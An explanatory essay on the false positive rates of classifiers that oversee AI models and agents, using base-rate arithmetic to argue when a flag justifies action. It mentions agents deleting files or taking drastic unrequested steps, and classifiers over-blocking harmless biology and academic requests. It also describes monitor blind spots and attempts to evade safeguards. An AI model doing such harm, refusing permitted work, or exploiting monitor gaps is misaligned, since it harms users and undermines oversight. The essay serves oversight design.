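Companies that build AI models, like universities, have to decide what to do with a detector's score. They run classifiers on users' requests, the models' answers, and the actions models take as agents carrying out tasks on a computer. Some of these classifiers are meant to detect misuse, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. Others are meant to detect misconduct by the model, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep. Companies use the resulting oversight signals to decide what to block or send to a person for review.

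Like essay and image detectors, classifiers that oversee AI systems will flag some harmless conduct. The share of their flags that is wrong depends on how often they err and how rare misconduct is. If serious misconduct is rare enough, most flags will be wrong, and no flag should count as a verdict. This argument doesn't hold where the conduct is common, as AI use was in the admissions essays of 2025.

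### How often safety classifiers flag harmless traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published many of the available figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a successor on live traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Nearly all live queries are harmless, so the false positive rate can't be noticeably higher than that.

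The newer system works in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes, scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because passing an exchange on does not refuse it. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a flag. Training heavily penalises a confident "harmful" score anywhere in a harmless exchange, because in use a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

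The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement because the first figure is a rate per conversation and the second is a rate per query. A conversation of eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, has about a 0.4% chance of at least one refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of queries, and two intermediate designs, which refused 0.036% and 0.038%, slightly less than the final system. The final system's main advantage is that it needs only about 3.5% of the older design's computing power.

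Agents produce more false flags because they do more things that could be dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Its false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from use by the company's employees. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 dangerous actions, but that sample is too small to give a precise rate.

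In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one fired, which happened in under 5% of sessions, a weaker model answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many of these flags were deliberate. The company keeps a "safety margin", blocking requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

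| Classifier | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers, January 2025 | Conversation | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Weapons classifiers, December 2025 | Query | 0.05% |
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Agent action | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Fable 5 safeguards, June 2026 | Session | Under 5% |

Some users can face a much higher false positive rate than the average. In a test from June 2026, the pseudonymous author seconds0 put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 (36%). The test was small and the classifier has changed since, but it shows that the 5% figure was a poor guide for a student or scientist. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

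Anthropic has since reduced these flags. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the first version of the classifier blocked almost all biology queries. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, asked outside experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Biology queries then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session than with Fable 5.

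Part of the 60% fall comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. Fewer flags alone therefore don't show that a classifier has become more accurate. Flags can also rise when a company closes a gap in its safeguards. After researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding more often.

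### One million transcripts

Suppose a company screens one million transcripts of sessions between users and a model, and ten contain serious misconduct. The classifier has a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. It flags nine of the ten bad transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

Now add a second check on the flagged transcripts. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it might clear 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones. But if it repeats half of the first classifier's mistakes, about 500 false flags survive even if it clears all the others:

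| Checks | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With an independent second check | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| With a check that repeats half the mistakes | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

At five minutes per transcript, a reviewer would need about 84 hours to read the first classifier's flags, 1.5 hours to read the 18 left by the independent check, and 42 hours to read the 508 left by the other check.

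Auto mode's two stages come close to the independent check. The first stage blocks or allows an action with a single token, is instructed to block when in doubt, and has a false positive rate of 8.5%. The second stage reads the same text but reasons before answering. It clears about 95% of the first stage's false flags and keeps about 89% of the true ones. Using the same input for both stages did less harm than one might expect, probably because many of the first stage's mistakes come from answering without reasoning and from its deliberate caution.

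Reasoning can't correct mistakes caused by missing information, though. Neither stage sees the agent's tool results, which keeps malicious text in them from influencing the classifier. If an agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, neither stage can tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

This arithmetic has long been a problem in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, first presented in 1999, Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 0.002% of the records belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% at the same FPR, that share falls to 58%, so the detection rate matters much less than the FPR.

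Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events a day. An FPR of 0.1% would then produce 100 false alarms and at most two real ones, so at most about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. The same could happen to AI companies as harmless use of their models grows.

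### How rare misconduct is

The figure of ten bad transcripts in a million is hypothetical, and no developer has published the real number. The best indirect evidence is SecurityBrief New Zealand's report on OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of sessions. None triggered the highest level of alert, and about 1,000 (at most about one in 10,000) triggered a moderate one. Many of those came from employees deliberately testing the system.

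This supports the claim that serious misconduct is rare, but the monitor's count excludes any cases it missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. That check is useful but limited, because employees report only what they notice.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded coding sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved each action themselves, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. More than nine in ten flagged sessions therefore contained no such harm, but these flags were not necessarily all false, because some sessions may have involved lesser harm or harm that the user requested.

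How rare the target is also depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, but many ask about biology. If a classifier blocks nearly all biology, the requests it flags are usually about biology, but almost none of them come from people with bad intent. Viewers make a similar mistake when they take a "Made with AI" label on a photo to mean that the scene is invented.

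Misconduct may also be more common in a smaller group. Suppose a company applies the classifier from the example only to accounts that other customers have reported for fraud, and one transcript in 100 is bad. About 90% of the flags would then be right. The claim that most flags are wrong holds for routine screening of all traffic but can be false in a targeted investigation.

### What a flag can justify

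A flag that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still be valuable. In the example, it raises the chance that a transcript is bad from one in 100,000 to about one in 112, which is a good reason to look at that transcript before others. It can also justify a precaution. If *p* is the chance that a flag is right, *M* the cost of letting real misconduct through and *F* the cost of acting against someone innocent, acting is worthwhile when:

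*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

With nine true flags for every 1,000 false ones, this holds if *M* is more than about 111 times *F*. Sending a harmless biology question to a weaker model does the user little harm, while helping to make a biological weapon could kill many people. A company can therefore defend blocking even if nearly every block is a mistake, which is roughly how Anthropic defends its first biology classifier. Closing the user's account on the same evidence is much harder to defend, because *F* is far larger.

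This reasoning has a weakness, because a large enough *M* justifies any number of false positives, and nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. Companies also have a commercial reason not to underestimate *F*. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

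Because detectors make errors, a single flag should not count as a finding of wrongdoing when misconduct is rare, but it can justify a minor, reversible precaution.

### Shifting traffic, tired reviewers and adapting users

Classifiers that oversee AI systems share several problems with authorship detectors. One is that a false positive rate measured on one kind of text or conversation may not hold for another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which are common in real use. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated one classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it refused 0.038% of live queries. The difference favoured users, but the calibration could not have predicted its direction.

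A company that has not yet used a classifier on live traffic knows even less about its false positive rate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set chosen to be difficult. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a separate test. The false positive rate on ordinary sessions should be lower than 5%, but the calibration does not show how much lower. If it were 5%, the probe would flag 50,000 of every million harmless sessions.

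People who review too many alarms stop paying attention to them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cited studies of people who monitor power stations and factories, which suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Axelsson also mentions the old security wisdom that an attacker should try to get around an alarm while a building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms will be laxer if it goes off.

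Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve potentially risky actions. Most of these actions were harmless, and users approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

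The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The experiment also included only dangerous commands, so it can't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have blocked. Even so, the testers' drop within a session is strong evidence of fatigue, because the classifier's results did not change with session length.

Reviewers can also trust a score too much, as some university staff did when they treated Turnitin's percentage as proof. Reviewers who do this need to read the transcript before they see the classifier's score, which is a different remedy from the fewer and better alarms that help tired reviewers.

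Users also adapt to classifiers. Some students run their essays through "humanizers", and people who want to misuse a model look for wording that a classifier misses. Honest users may turn off a check that interrupts them too often, which makes the system less safe. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

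### What a developer can check that a teacher cannot

A developer checking a flag often has much better evidence than a teacher, who may have only the finished essay. A transcript usually records the request, the answer and every command the agent ran. If a classifier flags an agent for deleting a database, a reviewer can read the command and check whether the database still exists. The developer can settle many flags this way without asking anyone to prove their innocence.

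This works only if the company keeps the record. Anthropic retains traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled blocking and logging for about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, so the classifier's log could not show what it would have flagged in them.

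Records also show what people did more clearly than why they did it. Developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a log of that work may look much like a log of a weapons project. A user's words can also be ambiguous. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode wrongly allowed and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but mistaken something the user said, such as "clean up the PR", for permission to take a much more drastic step.

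Developers can also recalibrate on live traffic by running a new classifier silently, counting what it would have flagged and adjusting the threshold before it affects anyone. Because nearly all of their traffic is harmless, the flagged share is a good estimate of the FPR. A university can't do this with current essays, because a high share of flags may mean that many students used AI. Live traffic is much less useful for estimating the miss rate, since real misconduct is rare and developers may never learn of the cases the classifier missed.

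A false flag on a transcript doesn't always harm a person. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so most false positives lead to just one extra attempt. The system hands the decision back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But if a false flag leads to a suspended account, a lost contract or an investigation of an employee, the person affected is in much the same position as a student wrongly accused of using AI.

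### Conditions for acting on a flag

Developers should first report a classifier's FPR for the people and tasks it actually judges, along with the unit the rate is based on, such as an action or a session, and the detection rate at the same threshold. A count of flags can't replace these figures because it includes false positives. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But at an FPR of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of a false block even if none of the actions are dangerous. Developers should also measure the FPR separately for groups that a classifier is likely to misjudge, such as biologists and security researchers.

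Teams that run oversight classifiers should also examine the false positives themselves. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as real detections. Much of the improvement in Anthropic's biology classifier came from working out which harmless questions it was blocking and writing rules for them.

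The response should also become more severe only as the evidence improves. A first flag might justify a warning, a weaker model or a request for the user's confirmation, but a suspension should require much stronger evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) makes a similar case for computer networks. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, because acting on every signal is wasteful when so many are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

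A company needs evidence that does not depend on the classifier before it imposes any sanction. A second classifier helps if it uses different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe, which reads the model's internal activity, correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. A person who reads the transcript can also supply independent evidence, if there are few enough cases to read carefully. According to the blog rud.is (2026), which discusses Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a second stage filters out false positives from Anthropic's internal monitoring and leaves about 50 cases a week for manual review.

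People also need a way to appeal, which requires telling them they were flagged. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers could not probe hidden safeguards as easily, so the safeguards could be narrower and produced very few false positives. But Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Users cannot object to a flag they don't know about, and the company then misses complaints that would reveal its mistakes.

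Appealing every flag would be impractical for people whose honest work triggers a classifier every day. Anthropic instead lets some security and life-science professionals apply for access with looser safeguards. Verifying an applicant provides evidence about that person, as a student's drafts do. But when Fable 5.1 came out, the company's most capable model with looser safeguards was available only to a set of organisations in the United States, so a biologist elsewhere could face the same false flags without that remedy.
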